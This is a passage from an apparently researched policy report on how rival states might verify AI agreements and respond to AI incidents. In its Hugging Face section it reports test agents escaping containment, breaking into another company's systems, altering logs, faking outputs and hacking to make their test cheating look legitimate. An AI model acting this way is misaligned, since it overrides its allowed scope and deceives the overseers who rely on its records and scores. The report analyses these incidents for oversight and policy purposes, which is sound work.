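| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Secure chip features, network devices and power sensors | States could "eventually" have six largely independent layers; no overall date | Low for intelligence, high for most other layers |

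Harack and colleagues' "not today" differs from Scher and colleagues' "today" because the two plans require different things of the host. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors stay beside the chips and would require operators to switch off any hardware that could not be checked satisfactorily. Harack and colleagues want checks that even armed forces and intelligence agencies would accept, and those need equipment that does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* states that greater access can often substitute for missing technology.

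If states signed a non-obstruction pledge soon, it would mainly cover entry to buildings and contact with staff. In five or ten years, it might mainly require states to leave installed devices alone and pass on their readings, which governments would probably find easier to accept.

The time estimates deserve caution. MIRI's November 2024 survey of methods put secure location reporting by chips at least two years away. In its 2026 summary, MIRI still listed better tamper-proofing as work to be done. The estimates also seem to depend on the work being funded. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no attention. They identified $4.1 million in 2024 funding for monitoring hardware, with another $2 million to $10 million expected after an announcement in 2025.

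Replacing insecure chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is one reason to prefer separate devices that operators can add to the chips they already have.

The reports are more convincing about which methods are worth building than about whether those methods would hold up against a determined government. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these four, but examined only technical feasibility. They left out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may well be harder than the technical ones for a pledge between rivals.

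### The secrecy problem

An inspector who can confirm exactly what a company trained could also learn how to copy it. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, can run the model elsewhere. The code reveals the company's methods, and the data may include private or classified material. If armed forces share the data centre, the records could show what they use AI for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that in some futures this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

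Secrecy can be an honest reason for refusing a request or just an excuse. Outsiders can more easily tell which it is if there was a way to answer the question behind the request without revealing the secret.

"Confidential computing" is the remedy closest to use. The chip keeps data encrypted and releases it only to a program that both sides have approved. A Verifier could run an agreed test on a model and receive the result without seeing the weights. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But a successful pilot between willing partners is weak evidence of how the technology would hold up between hostile states. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and an American or Chinese Verifier may not trust chips that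 the other side's companies designed.

A trusted cluster divides control between the Verifier and the host. The Verifier supplies and operates the chips, so it can trust the results, while the host guards the room and limits what leaves it, perhaps to a single "yes" or "no". Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a data centre that both sides have verified. The idea does not depend on any single chip being perfectly secure, but Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the open tasks.

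Baker and colleagues recommend simple sensors that both sides inspect and that cannot send data out freely. Interviewers could keep to agreed questions, and hosts could escort inspectors, as they did in nuclear arms control. These precautions are available now and resemble the managed access that governments already know from the chemical weapons treaty. AI systems might one day act as auditors whose memory the host could erase afterwards, but Baker and colleagues think it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

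The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let the agency's staff see training data under supervision, with a log of who saw what and protection against copying. The agency would share details of a declared run with other governments only if it found a violation. This limit on sharing is a legal safeguard, and a government that expects spies among the inspectors may also want a physical one.

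No remedy yet covers military systems well. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain "limited" even after five years of serious effort. Until that changes, governments will probably insist on excluding military sites from any pledge, which would leave inspectors unable to say what happens there.

### Do FLOP thresholds measure the right thing?

Computation may be the wrong quantity to measure, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model each year. If better methods cut the computation needed for some dangerous ability by a factor of ten, the 29,000 chip-days in the example would shrink to 2,900, or 100 chips for a month. To keep covering that ability, the ceiling would have to fall, and the Verifier would have to watch much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search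 for undeclared chips to be the first part of the system to fail as this happens.

Another weakness is that a limit on the main training run does not cover computation done afterwards. Companies improve finished models through post-training, which is further training for particular skills or behaviour, and a model may also perform better if it computes for longer before it answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concedes that the size of a training run is unlikely to remain a sufficient guide to danger.

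Supporters of thresholds can point to the draft treaty, which sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training and allows its technical body to change the thresholds. Under the assumptions above, 1,000 chips would reach the post-training limit in about three days. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training, so that the ceiling would remain useful for longer. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computation can work indefinitely, but they see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against abilities that will eventually spread. The same records would also help enforce other rules, such as one requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely.

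These replies make a reasonable case for thresholds as a temporary tool, but each needs more access. A post-training limit requires closer recording, because the forbidden runs are smaller. To check widespread use of a model, inspectors must know where every large copy runs. A ban on certain research would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers, since developing new ideas takes few chips. A state that had promised only to let inspectors count chips and read meters could keep that promise and still refuse to let them interview its researchers.

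## What do responders to an AI incident need from governments?

When an AI system in one country causes harm in another, responders need the host state (the state where the system runs) to pass on warnings, protect evidence, help shut the system off and let investigators look for the cause. In the two best-documented incidents of 2026, though, a company held most of what responders needed, and no government is known to have refused them anything. So evidence of how states behave under pressure has to come from cyberattacks, nuclear accidents, a pandemic and military crises.

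### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off and the agents running in closed test environments. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. It did not yet know which model was behind the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

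OpenAI did not know the source of the attack at first either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to a set of Hugging Face credentials. They sent these to Hugging Face on 20 July, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. That same day, nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public on 21 July.

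OpenAI could have acted sooner, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software store, and they took the store offline. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests two days later.

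Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so no government had to warn another.

### The Medicare breach

The Australian breach happened earlier but took much longer to become known. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

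TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach at 84 days. The company didn't notice the breach for almost eight weeks, then took about four more to report it, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. No evidence has emerged that the US government knew of the breach during that time or held back a warning.

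The Australian government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, took the portal offline that evening and rated the impact as low. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and ministers later described the harm as minor.

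Investigators got their information from OpenAI and from Australia's own servers. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, contacted the company directly on 16 September. Services Australia searched its logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had not reported. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia therefore seems never to have asked Washington to make OpenAI produce evidence, and nobody knows how Washington would have answered.

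### From detection to cause

No treaty sets out what a host state owes to people responding to an AI incident. The duties in this table are inferred from the two cases.

| Stage | What the host state must do | What it must refrain from |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Make companies monitor their systems and report serious incidents | Silencing staff who raise an alarm |
| Warning | Tell the affected state before all the facts are in | Holding the message back until its own inquiry ends |
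| Preserving records | Order companies to freeze logs and copies of the model | Destroying or altering evidence |
| Tracing the system | Let the company and the victim compare evidence | Denying involvement before checking |
| Containment | Be able to order a shutdown and confirm that no copy is running | Protecting a system because it is valuable |
| Finding the cause | Admit investigators to the model, records and staff | Narrowing the inquiry or punishing people who talk |

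Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did, but Services Australia seems to have learned of the breach only from OpenAI's email. Domestic rules do little to bring such incidents to a government's attention. In the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin point out that the White House accord of September 2026 does not require companies to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. They also write that many of the best technical experts in China work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models.

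A warning also needs someone to receive it. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning and was not read until a routine check of the inbox on Friday afternoon. A staffed line, such as the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up, would avoid this delay. Deciding when to send a warning is harder, because taking time to make sure it is correct may make it too late to be useful. After a government review, Australia plans to require companies to report AI incidents within a fixed time, and those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they support mandatory reporting, according to the Romanian news article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*.

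The government that receives a warning may want secrecy too. On 18 September the security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Secrecy can protect a system while it is being repaired, but it also keeps other countries with the same weakness from learning about the breach.

Preserved records made it possible to trace the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's responders saved the files that agents had stored in an outside account, then removed them from public view. The files included the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have been as sure of the link alone. If they had been in rival countries, either government could have stopped them from comparing this evidence by forbidding its company to share security data with foreigners.

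Evidence may also be spread across several companies and countries. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the intrusion. The agents also tampered with some of the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR and Redwood Research, two American nonprofits that study AI risks, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the same title that agents altered some logs of their actions, but the investigators saw no successful change to the source of their transcripts. More than 7% of the transcripts did contain false outputs that agents had produced on purpose, but these were all tests that were easy to spot.

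When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. American investigators thus relied on a Chinese model to trace an attack by an American one. Trade or security rules could one day cut off access to such a model, even if nobody intended to obstruct an investigation.

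Containment took longer than tracing, even though OpenAI was trying to help. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped. It ended all training and use of the model itself on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more copy from the same family. A foreign government could not have confirmed any of this without help from the company or the host state.

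Outside investigators got the least access when they looked for the cause. METR thinks this work requires running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread or how good the company's own investigation was. Wijk told a reporter that the AI tools used to analyse the transcripts were "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

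Even this narrow inquiry changed the explanation for the attack. In July, OpenAI said its agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. The investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI has still not published the instructions its researchers gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

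### The UN norms on response teams

The closest existing promise on incident response concerns cyberattacks. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. One is that states should not "conduct or knowingly support activity to harm the information systems" of another state's authorised emergency response teams, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. Another is that states should "respond to appropriate requests for assistance" from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to appropriate requests to curb such attacks from their own territory.

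In December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms, and the members reaffirmed them by consensus in 2021 and 2025. Another expert report in 2021 advised that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory should acknowledge the notice, and that doing so does not mean accepting the accusation. This would suit AI incidents well, because a government could reply at once without admitting anything.

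The norms would still have covered little of what responders needed in 2026. They protect a response team's computers but not its access to records or witnesses. The norm on assistance applies to malicious acts against critical infrastructure. If an agent breaks into a statistics website while looking for data on medical spending, the act may not be malicious and the website may not be critical infrastructure. The norm also covers only "appropriate" requests, so a government can decide which ones deserve an answer.

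There is little evidence of compliance, because no body monitors it and states seldom disclose attacks on their response teams or requests that went unanswered. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and flooded the electricity companies' phone lines so that people could not report the failure. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denies involvement. If the charge is right, Russia broke the norm against damaging critical infrastructure within months of agreeing to it. The attackers also hindered the response, but the norm on response teams does not cover this because they targeted the companies' phones rather than a national team's computers.

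Russia has also granted a request. In January 2022 its security service announced the arrest of 14 alleged members of REvil, a criminal group that extorted money by locking victims' computers, and said it had acted at Washington's request. The cooperation broke down within weeks, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Moscow probably lost little by making the arrests, so they are better evidence of its willingness to give up criminals than of what it would do if its own officials were under suspicion.

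### The nuclear accident conventions

Nuclear accidents have led to firmer promises. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected radiation that morning. States negotiated two conventions through the IAEA within five months.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify others "forthwith" if an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could endanger another country. The state must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, followed by information that helps others limit the harm. Each state also keeps a contact point available around the clock. The duty to notify covers facilities run by companies under the state's control, so a government must report accidents at private reactors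 too. A similar rule for AI would make the state answerable for a delay like OpenAI's.

The Convention on Assistance is weaker. A state asked for help must promptly decide whether it can give any, but it may decline. The state that suffered the accident need not ask for help, and it directs any help given on its territory. Neither convention gives foreign investigators a right to examine the site.

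The duty to notify covers only some military accidents. It applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which can include a reactor on a warship. For accidents with nuclear weapons, a state "may" notify others but does not have to. The five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 and 1987 that they would do so voluntarily. Russia showed little openness after an explosion at one of its naval test sites in August 2019, when several monitoring stations stopped sending data and officials changed their account of what had exploded.

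Civil accidents can also go unreported. In autumn 2017, instruments across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied that the complex was the source. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia may have had no duty to notify anyone. A rule that required warnings only for "serious" AI incidents would allow the same argument.

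### China and the COVID-19 inquiries

An investigation can harm a state more than a warning can, because it may show that the state was at fault. China faced this prospect over the origin of COVID-19. A team of international experts, working with the World Health Organization (WHO), visited the country in January and February 2021. The team asked for raw data on 174 early patients but received summaries, according to Dominic Dwyer, one of its members. The joint report in March called an escape from a laboratory "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the question needed more study and that the team had struggled to get raw data.

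In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase of its investigation into the origins of COVID-19, which would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China refused, and a deputy health minister accused WHO of arrogance towards science. WHO had no power to enter the laboratories without China's consent.

WHO then set up a standing group of experts, which reported in June 2025. The group found that most of the available evidence pointed to the virus having passed from animals to people, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of the laboratories' work and safety. Other governments had also withheld the unpublished intelligence behind their claims about a leak. Chinese officials say China has shared what it had and investigators should look elsewhere.

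China might have refused the audit even if it had no laboratory accident to hide, because American politicians had been accusing it of causing the pandemic and it could have seen the audit as hostile. The refusal is therefore not reliable evidence of an accident. Whatever the reason for it, investigators were left without the information an audit could have provided.

### Unanswered hotlines

Governments sometimes refuse even to talk. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Contact did not break off entirely, as the two countries' top diplomats met in Munich two weeks later.

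China had already cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. The talks resumed only after a summit in November 2023. Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official, said in 2021 that when the United States had used a hotline to China, it had rung in an "empty room" for hours.

American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety device that should be most reliable when relations are at their worst. Chinese officials have often treated contact as a benefit that the other side can lose by behaving badly. Because of this difference, an AI incident channel could fail even with good technology and enough staff, most likely if one side believes the incident is an attack.

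### Do states resist investigation most?

A state can give a warning in a few sentences, whereas assistance may bring foreigners onto its territory, and an investigation lets those foreigners look for fault. If states mainly want to avoid blame and protect secrets, we would expect them to resist investigation most, and their written promises fit this expectation. The table includes WHO's International Health Regulations, which applied to China during the pandemic.

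| Promise | Warning | Assistance | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN cyber norms (voluntary) | Acknowledge a notice from the affected state | Respond to "appropriate" requests | Make reasonable efforts to help establish what happened |
| 1986 nuclear conventions (binding) | Notify at once if a dangerous release may cross a border | Decide promptly whether to help | Report the known or assumed cause, with no duty to admit investigators |
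| International Health Regulations (binding) | Notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event | Consider WHO's offer of help | Answer WHO's questions, with no duty to admit investigators |

States act less consistently. The Soviet Union was willing to explain the Chernobyl accident as long as it controlled the explanation. Its warning came late, but four months after the accident its scientists gave a long account to foreign experts in Vienna. They blamed the operators and played down faults in the reactor's design. The IAEA's advisers acknowledged those faults only in 1992.

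Governments may also resist outside help. After the submarine Kursk sank in August 2000, Russia waited four days before accepting British and Norwegian help. Foreign rescuers would see a modern warship up close, and accepting them would mean admitting that the Russian navy could not cope.

Early information on COVID-19 was uneven too. China told WHO about the outbreak within days, but a Shanghai laboratory released the first genome of the virus on 11 January 2020 without official approval. The authorities closed the laboratory the next day for "rectification".

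States seem to resist independent investigation most, but a handful of well-known failures can't prove this. Successful warnings attract less attention, and investigators usually ask states for more than a hotline requires. The cases better fit a more general explanation, that states resist any step that would expose their mistakes or secrets. It is easier for a state to give a warning when another party is to blame than when the warning would amount to a confession.

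AI may make investigations even more sensitive, because the access METR wants would expose a company's secrets. Governments could probably accept a duty to warn within a day much sooner than they could accept that kind of access. If the system belonged to an army or intelligence service, the government might refuse to admit it existed.

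## Why would rivals make this promise, and when would they break it?

Rival governments would promise not to obstruct checks if each thought that inspecting the other's AI programme was worth opening its own to inspection. Either would have a reason to break the promise once obstruction seemed worth the loss of cooperation. Both judgements depend heavily on how much inspectors would reveal.

### Gains and costs

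The most direct gain is reassurance, which can benefit the inspected state as much as the inspectors. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors as industrial spies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) report in *Dual Use Deception* that the officials also saw an advantage in inspections, which would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. An AI power that could prove it was keeping to an agreed limit might reassure a rival in the same way.

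The pledge could also bring earlier warning of shared dangers, such as an AI agent that breaks into another country's computers. Even hostile governments can both want that warning.

A third gain is the chance to see inside a rival's data centres. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that states negotiate for disarmament, stability or advantage, and that policymakers have often pursued several of these aims at once. A government that signs partly for this access should assume that its rival has the same motive.

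The most obvious risk of allowing inspections is leaked secrets, but inspectors may also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", in the Admiralty's words. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that British ministers feared France would stop trusting Britain's guarantee to defend it if it learned of the shortage. A government that has exaggerated its AI capabilities could have a similar fear.

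A state that makes the pledge also gives up some freedom to race. The pledge doesn't limit AI development, but a state under effective inspection can't secretly exceed a limit it has accepted elsewhere, and its rival may notice early if it speeds up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that slows down for safety becomes less secure if its rival keeps going. The paper adds that defeat by a rival seems an immediate danger, while the danger from AI systems that depart from their makers' intentions lies in the future. Governments may therefore give the later danger too little weight.

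Even if an agreement would leave both states better off, they may not reach one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a tension between the benefits rivals share and each one's wish for the best possible deal. Washington and Beijing could both want inspections and still argue for years about whose data centres should be inspected first.

### Transparency against security

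Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom limit their arms, even when both sides would save money by doing so, because the openness needed to prove compliance reveals too much. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

In Coe and Vaynman's account, monitoring must reveal enough for the watching state to catch cheating in time, but not so much that it would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, and then no deal that depends on inspections is possible. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The main model has one state that might arm and one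 that watches, but they show in an appendix that the main results hold when both might arm.

In the model, a state that wants to break the deal can arm secretly while inspectors are still there, or it can shut them out first and then arm, which is close to obstruction. Shutting them out brings punishment sooner, but it prevents the rival from attacking while inspectors can still see inside. A state that fears attack may therefore shut inspectors out early in a crisis, when its rival most wants reassurance.

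Iraq continued to obstruct weapons inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and this misreading contributed to the invasion of 2003.

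Coe and Vaynman also examine arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. The arms races in the three settings they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in important cases, but it did not necessarily cause every failure to agree in those periods.

The theory fits AI well. Satellites can't show what chips are computing, so a state has to let others in, and the methods that best reveal whether it is complying also expose the most unrelated information. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres and question them about their work. These inspectors would probably catch most forbidden training runs at the sites they watched, but they would also learn how a leading company builds its models.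 AI is harder in one respect than the cases Coe and Vaynman studied, because a spy with access to a model can steal it by copying its weights, which isn't possible with a weapon such as a battleship.

The severity of the problem depends on what other secrets are kept near whatever is being inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at sites run by civilian firms than at military sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accordingly recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations. A neutral monitor could also help if both sides believed it was impartial and free of spies, but the inspections in Iraq show how hard that is to guarantee.

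Harack and colleagues expect workable compromises between transparency and security for most of the AI agreements they examine. Much of their optimism depends on the remedies for leaked secrets described earlier, which are unfinished. For now, transparency and security probably conflict severely in any check that goes much beyond counting chips and reading power meters.

### Is AI in the "dead zone"?

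Vaynman and Volpe ask why states have managed to control some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. They look at how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because someone inspecting a technology that is used everywhere will also learn about much else.

Nuclear technology is hard to sort into military and civilian, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But states could tolerate close inspection because the technology has few uses and is usually kept apart from other activities. Anti-satellite weapons were more difficult. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on them to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could approach satellites in orbit. The Americans insisted that the shuttle would not be used as a weapon but struggled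 to find a way to prove it. A US government report in 1984 concluded that the information inspectors gathered could pose an "unacceptable risk".

Of the 24 technologies in the study, five have at some time been both widely used and hard to sort into military and civilian uses: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". States reached almost no arms control agreements on technologies in this zone, and the exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable".

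That verdict is strongest for rules about how armed forces use AI. A limit on the size of training runs, by contrast, applies to civilian and military runs alike, so an inspector has to establish how large a run was but doesn't need to know its purpose. Coe and Vaynman give a similar example from the interwar years, when the powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles instead of trying to distinguish tanks from tractors. Such a ban would have been easier to check but very costly for the civilian economy, and a strict ceiling on training would have the same drawback.

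The verdict is also an extrapolation, because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support other weapons or form part of them, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of that sort. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which makes them more like nuclear plants than like software in general. The comparison is limited, though, because a data centre's products, unlike a nuclear plant's, may end up in every ministry and industry.

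For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour and its effects instead of limiting capabilities, but states can then respond only after the damage is done. Incident response already works this way, so on their theory a pledge not to hinder responders has better prospects than a pledge not to hinder checks on training runs. That advantage shrinks if responders need to examine the model and its training to find out what went wrong.

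### When keeping the promise pays

Game theorists often study promises like this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each government chooses whether to allow the agreed checks or obstruct them. Each does best in that round by obstructing while the other cooperates, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both obstruct.

Let R be each government's payoff in a round when both cooperate, P its payoff when both obstruct, and T its payoff when it alone obstructs. Each government weights the next round's payoff by δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, a payoff in the next round counts half as much as the same payoff now. Suppose each government responds to any obstruction by obstructing in every later round.

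A government that keeps the promise gets R in every round, worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). One that breaks it gets T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from obstructing, and the bottom is the difference between the payoffs for obstructing alone and for mutual obstruction. The payoffs in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured what these outcomes are worth to Washington or Beijing.

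| Case | T | R | P | Lowest δ at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Obstructing alone brings a much larger prize | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Leaks make cooperation less valuable | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

Leaks can therefore weaken the promise nearly as much as more than doubling the prize would. Better protection for secrets would make the promise easier to keep as well as to sign.

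Faster checks also help because, as Harack and colleagues point out, δ rises when rivals interact more often or notice a breach sooner. A government with a δ of 0.5 from one year to the next has a δ of about 0.94 from one month to the next, so monthly checks could restrain it where yearly checks would barely do so. Monthly checks work only if the state can't finish what it is hiding within a month of obstruction. They would be too slow for the three-day training run in the earlier example.

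A high enough δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play the game against an AI system, sets R at 30, T at 37 and P at 17, which gives a threshold of 0.35. The game continues after each round with a probability of 0.8, well above the threshold, but constant mutual defection is still stable because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. A public pledge might help by making each government's expectations clear to the other.

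### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a rival always notices obstruction. If it instead notices each act with probability q and never accuses an innocent state, the condition becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + q(R − P)). With the starting payoffs, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the rival notices half of all obstruction, and to 0.8 if it notices a quarter. Noticing only a quarter may be realistic for secret sites. Baker and colleagues think inspections would struggle to find data centres that a state had put underwater or otherwise hidden with strong security.

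Late detection also weakens the promise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an AI agreement between a leading country and a follower, notes that a cheat loses less when its rival discovers the breach late, so deterrence requires more monitoring. The paper also finds that neither country will accept a verification burden greater than its gain from cooperation. In practice, monitoring produces false alarms, so a government that retaliated permanently over one late visa could destroy a useful arrangement by mistake.

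A more serious omission is the possibility of a decisive lead. The threat of future punishment does not deter a state that expects to win the race before the punishment begins. Critics of the AI race warn in Lawfare that winning could bring unassailable military dominance and that coming second "could mean annihilation". If governments believe this, T becomes very large and the threshold approaches 1.

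The belief that the race will soon be over also lowers δ. A government might normally weight next year at 0.9 but see a 30% chance that someone will win before then. Its effective δ is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, which is enough in the starting case but not in the other two. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that when players in experiments know which round will be the last, cooperation tends to collapse towards the end. But the end may be less final than governments think. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that the race stops when one side develops superintelligence, though it acknowledges that the loser might keep trying.

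The situation may also not be a prisoner's dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 points in a round when both race and 1 when both are cautious. Governments with such preferences would have no reason to make the promise, and no value of δ would change that. But over the whole game, racing also risks disaster. Two players who are always cautious expect 59 points each, while two who always race expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Caution is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Whether rivals want a pledge may depend on how dangerous they think AI is, and officials in Washington and Beijing may disagree about that.

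Finally, the model assumes that breaches will be punished. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The institute also doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical. If Beijing expected no response to a breach, it could obstruct verification or incident response and still receive the benefits of cooperation.

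### What a refusal would mean

A pledge may also change how other states interpret a refusal. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 inspection requests, 100 go to states that are cheating. Cheating states refuse 80% of the time, and honest states, which also have secrets to protect, refuse 20%. That makes 80 refusals by cheating states and 180 by honest ones, so there is a 31% chance that a state that refuses is cheating.

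Now suppose a pledge leads honest states to refuse only 5% of the time, perhaps because it comes with agreed rules for protecting secrets. Honest states would then refuse 45 times, and a refusal would imply a 64% chance that the state is cheating. These figures are also illustrative.

| Situation | Refusals by cheats (100 requests) | Refusals by honest states (900 requests) | Chance that a refusing state is cheating |
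|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Pledge | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Pledge, and cheats adapt | 20 | 45 | 31% |

Cheats would have good reason to respond by refusing less often. If they refused only 20% of requests, the chance that a refusing state is cheating would fall back to 31%. They would then have to admit inspectors 80 times in every 100 requests instead of 20, which would give inspectors more opportunities to find something. But a cheat that has moved its forbidden work to an undeclared site risks little by opening its declared ones. Consent would also be less reassuring than before, because the share of cheats among states that admit inspectors would rise from just under 3% to almost 9%.

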